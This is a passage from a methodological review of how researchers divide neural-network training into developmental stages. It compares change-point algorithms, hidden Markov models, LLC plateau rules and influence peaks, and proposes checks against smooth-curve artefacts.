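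As a control on the index, Rahbar shuffled the labels that the linguistic tests relied on, and the average index across 11 finished models dropped from 113.1 to 11.8. This is good evidence that the index depends on real linguistic information, but it doesn't test the change-point search. Rahbar could have tested that by running PELT on a smooth rise with the same amount of noise. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, PELT found no significant change point, although the index reached about 291 early in training and then fell to near zero. Rahbar suspects that the extreme values are curve-fitting errors.

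Uneven checkpoints also complicate the study of 67 kinds of grammar by Manna and colleagues, who saved checkpoints more densely early in training. The dates from ruptures, one of their two algorithms, all fall between steps 3,450 and 9,750. At least six checkpoints come before that range and at least six after it, so these dates too lie towards the middle of the list of checkpoints. The dates from ruptures and the other algorithm, CUSUM, can differ greatly for a single kind of grammar. For one test of verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and ruptures gives 8,200. For one test of questions, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives 9,750.

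### Hidden states in smooth training

A hidden Markov model describes a training run as a sequence of states researchers cannot observe directly. Each state has its own typical values for the measured quantities, and at each checkpoint the run has some probability of staying in its state or moving to another. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to 14 statistics of a network's parameters, including their average size and how widely they vary.

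They trained each kind of network with 40 seeds and set aside a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. For comparison, they fitted a hidden Markov model to the overall size of the weights alone, and grouped the checkpoints with k-means, which ignores their order in time.

| What the network learned | States, 14 statistics | States, one statistic | Groups, k-means | Path through the states |
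|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock addition | 6 | 15 | 16 | Forks |
| Clock addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | 10 | Single line |
| Odd-or-even task | 6 | 13 | 16 | Forks |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 5 | 10 | 16 | Single line |
| Photographs, destabilised | 5 | 15 | 16 | Forks |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | 11 | 16 | Single line |

Hu and colleagues describe training on the photographs as smooth and insensitive to the seed, but their segmentation model divided it into five states, as many as in the destabilised version. It divided training on the digits into six, the same number as for clock addition, the standard example of grokking. The number of states is therefore weak evidence of whether training has stages.

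The training run on photographs comes close to a real case of the ramp. The overall size of the weights increased at every move from one state to the next, and the model that used only this statistic cut the run into ten pieces. This kind of hidden Markov model can't represent gradual drift within a state, so it describes the drift as a series of moves between states. The criterion used to choose the number of states can't test whether a smooth curve would fit better, because it only compares models with different numbers of states.

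Testing on held-out runs does not settle whether a method finds stages or imposes them. All 40 photograph runs went through the same five states in the same order because they all followed nearly the same smooth course, and an algorithm will divide similar courses in much the same places. Agreement between seeds shows that the course of training is reproducible, but not that it has stages.

The forks are more informative. In clock addition, the fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, while slower ones also passed through state 2, or through states 5 and 2. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long runs took to learn the task, compared with 9% for the photographs. Part of that 98% is automatic, because a run that learns late spends longer in the states that come before learning. But the forks correspond to real differences between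 runs, such as how far the weights shrank after the network had memorised its examples.

The forks also depended on the training set-up. When the team added layer normalisation and used smaller batches, the network learned clock addition about 30 times faster, and every run went through the same three states in the same order. When they removed two stabilising features from the photograph network, forks appeared. In the stabilised version of clock addition, memorisation and generalisation still fell in different states, but the other states were not necessary for learning to add.

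### When a plateau is only a slower stretch

Unlike a search for flat steps, the plateau rule would find no boundaries in a noiseless ramp. Its weakness is that it also accepts points where the slope comes close to zero without reaching it. Hoogland and colleagues calculated the slope of the LLC against the logarithm of the training step *t*. That slope is related to the ordinary one by

dλ/d(log *t*) = *t* · dλ/d*t*.

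Since *t* is positive, the LLC's slope against *t* is zero exactly when its slope against log *t* is, so a true peak or trough in the LLC appears on both axes. But the two slopes can have their near-zero minima at different points, and one can have a minimum where the other has none. For example, if the slope against log *t* swings smoothly between 1.5 and 0.5, it has a minimum at each 0.5, but the slope against *t* is that slope divided by *t* and may have no minima.

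| Training step | Slope against log *t* | Slope per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 2,300 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 53,500 | 1.5 | 0.028 |

On the logarithmic axis, the curve's slope dips around step 2,300 and then rises again. If the researcher counts any minimum in the slope below 0.6 as a plateau, this dip is a boundary. On the ordinary axis, the slope falls throughout, so it has no minimum and there is no boundary at any threshold.

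The language model has boundaries of both kinds. The LLC falls in LM3 and rises in the spans on either side, so LM3's boundaries, at steps 6,500 and 8,500, are a peak and a trough. The LLC rises on both sides of the boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000, so these are more likely to depend on the threshold and the choice of axis. In the regression network, the boundaries at steps 40,000 and 320,000 are turning points, while those at 1,000 and 126,000 are not.

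A turning point is not necessarily the more meaningful boundary. The fall in LM3 did not recur in every later run, whereas the model's first use of token positions is evidence for the boundary at step 900 that does not depend on the LLC.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are sensitive to the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of axis and the threshold. Smoothing matters because noise creates false turning points. If a curve rises between neighbouring checkpoints by one standard deviation of the noise, it will appear to fall about 24% of the time. Averaging the checkpoints in blocks of five would remove nearly all of these false falls, but it could hide a real pause shorter than five checkpoints.

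To reduce this noise, the team gave the estimator's random walk the same random nudges and batches of data at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother, especially late in training. But they used fewer walks per checkpoint for the additional language models to save time. That may be one reason LM5 split into further spans in three of the five seeds.

#### Boundaries set by eye

Urdshals and Urdshals divided the training of their list-sorting network into stages by looking for a combination of changes "visible by eye", such as a curve becoming less steep or reversing direction, or a new pattern in what the attention heads copied. They say they would not have defined the stage in which both heads handle overlapping numbers if they had placed boundaries only at minima and maxima and ignored the heads.

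The loss and the LLC stay nearly level during that stage, so the plateau rule would treat it as a boundary. The evidence that it is a stage comes from the network's structure rather than the shape of a curve.

Boundaries judged by eye are harder for another researcher to reproduce, particularly when the measures disagree. In the version without layer normalisation, a count of the independent patterns in the heads fell while the network still got only 20% of its answers right. The LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them. A researcher who relied on the count would have placed the boundary too early.

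### The vocabulary spurt

Psychologists have faced the same question about how children learn words. Many believed that children go through a vocabulary spurt in their second year, when they suddenly begin to learn words much faster. If a researcher dates the spurt to the first week in which a child learns ten new words, any child whose learning speeds up steadily will eventually be counted as having a spurt.

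Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, used a stricter test. They repeatedly measured 38 children and fitted a logistic curve and a quadratic curve to each child's rate of word learning. The logistic curve is S-shaped and has a point where the rate rises fastest, while the quadratic curve bends but has no such point. They counted a spurt only if the logistic curve fitted better.

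Only five of the 38 children (13%) passed. The other 33 may still have learned faster over time, because a quadratic curve can describe steady acceleration. Faster learning alone is therefore not evidence of a separate stage, and researchers who never fit a smooth alternative can mistake gradual acceleration for one.

Fitting only an S-shaped curve cannot show whether an infant had a vocabulary spurt, because such a curve always has a midpoint. The midpoint can show only when the infant's vocabulary grew fastest. *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* uses a logistic curve for each infant to estimate this timing, based on 617 measurements from 45 infants aged 16 to 30 months. The study compares the theory that a child's thinking changes with the theory that experience of words simply accumulates until it produces a spurt-like pattern. The accumulation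 theory corresponds to continuous change in a network.

Researchers could apply Ganger and Brent's method to networks without much difficulty. They would fit a stepped curve and a smooth curve of similar flexibility to the run from each seed, then count the runs in which the stepped curve predicted held-out checkpoints better. They would learn more this way than by averaging the runs first, which can hide sudden changes.

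#### What happens between measurements

Sparse measurements can misrepresent either kind of curve. *The kleineWeltentdecker App*, which describes a smartphone diary of children's development, quotes Karen Adolph and colleagues' complaint that research comparing children of different ages has produced "a gallery of before and after snapshots". A child may take a few steps one day, none for a week and then a few more. Tests a month apart could record this as a single change from not walking to walking.

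Long intervals between measurements can also hide a bend in the trajectory. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* illustrates this with a quadratic curve measured at intervals of one to nine years. Straight lines joining yearly measurements follow the curve closely, but a single line across all nine years leaves out the bend. The largest distance between the curve and a line joining two measurements grows with the square of the interval, so it is 81 times as large over nine years as over one.

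Checkpoints have the same weakness. Most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. At that spacing, a smooth rise that takes 300 steps and starts at a random time has a 70% chance of falling entirely between two checkpoints, where no segmentation algorithm can recover its shape.

### Influence peaks as a second instrument

The best defence of a segmentation is that a different kind of measurement gives the same boundaries. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, proposed a measurement based on the influence of training examples. One example's influence on another is how much the loss on the second would change if the first had slightly more weight in training. To estimate it at a checkpoint, they sampled nearby parameter settings with a random walk and measured whether the losses on the two examples rose and fell together.

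Singular learning theory predicts that this influence should be unusually strong during a transition. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives probability *p* to an old solution and 1 − *p* to a new one. The chance of being in either solution adds to the covariance between the two losses by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in loss on the first example) × (difference in loss on the second).

If the new solution lowers both losses by 2, this term is 0.04 when the old solution has 99% of the probability, 0.36 when it has 90%, and 1 when the two solutions are equally likely. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of the transition, and the peak should be highest for the examples on which the solutions differ most.

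The team first tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. These effects peaked when the network's internal representations of the categories split apart. Retraining without individual examples gave a similar pattern, and briefly removing an example did the most damage when its influence was at its peak.

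This is strong evidence that an example's effect depends on when the network sees it. But learning in linear networks follows smooth equations, so the experiment also shows that influence can peak without any discontinuity. For the single pattern of strength 1 that starts at 0.001, making the pattern 1% stronger in the training data lowers the loss on the original pattern by about 0.004 when the network has learned 10% of it, 0.010 when it has learned half, and 0.002 when it has learned 90%. Influence peaks around the middle of the rise because learning is fastest there.

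#### Influence in language models

In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, Lee and colleagues found that the influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to strengthen by step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined. The overall development was much the same under the four combinations of settings they tried, but the public checkpoints were too sparse to show what happened between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

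They therefore trained a new model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. The influence between repeated parts of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and levelled off, while the influence between unrepeated parts stayed low. The attention scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before the influence did.

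The influence estimate's agreement with the attention scores is more convincing than agreement with the LLC would be. The influence estimate and the LLC both rely on random walks around a checkpoint, so they could share the errors that Ji and colleagues found in large models. Attention scores come directly from the network. Because the influence estimate and the attention scores agree, the change is unlikely to be an artefact of the estimator, but both would also rise during a fast, smooth change.

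The team also tested whether the timing had a causal effect. They trained several copies of a three-million-parameter transformer from the same starting parameters on the same data in the same order. In each copy, they gave tokens that repeat an earlier pattern four times their usual weight during a different 500-step period.

| When the tokens had extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
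| Before about step 2,000 | Delayed or disrupted |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Formed at about the usual time |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner |

The same change to the data could therefore hinder or help the network, depending on when it came. This difference is better evidence for a developmental period than a bend in a curve is. But 500-step treatments can't show whether the network's sensitivity changed suddenly or gradually, and the copies all started with the same parameters.

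### Checks a segmentation should pass

A segmentation is more trustworthy if its method reports few boundaries in smooth curves, and if the boundaries stay similar with new seeds, a second method and reasonable changes in settings. The check on smooth curves matters most here, because a method can place similar boundaries on a steady slope across seeds, as happened with the photograph runs. Researchers could do this check by fitting a smooth curve without pauses to their measurements, adding realistic noise many times, and counting the boundaries the method reports.

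| Segmentation | Smooth curve | Other seeds or models | Second method | Changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, plateaus | Not reported | Passed for most spans; LM5 varied | Mixed: curvature showed one of four boundaries, but other measures roughly matched | Sensitive |
| Hu and colleagues, hidden states | Failed: five states in smooth training | Passed | Failed: other methods gave different numbers | Not reported |
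| Manna and colleagues, change points | Not reported | One model only | Failed: the two algorithms often disagreed | Not reported |
| Rahbar, change point | Not reported | Failed: no change point in the larger model | Not reported | Not reported |
| Urdshals and Urdshals, by eye | Not reported | Three seeds of the standard version | Mixed: a rule based on peaks and troughs would lose one stage | No fixed settings to vary |

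The hidden Markov model's failure is evidence only against treating its states as stages, since its forks still distinguish fast runs from slow ones. The plateau rule has the best record on new seeds, but its boundaries could be pauses in a smooth process. Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by using the small language model's unused checkpoints to see whether the doubtful boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 remain when the spacing, smoothing and threshold change.
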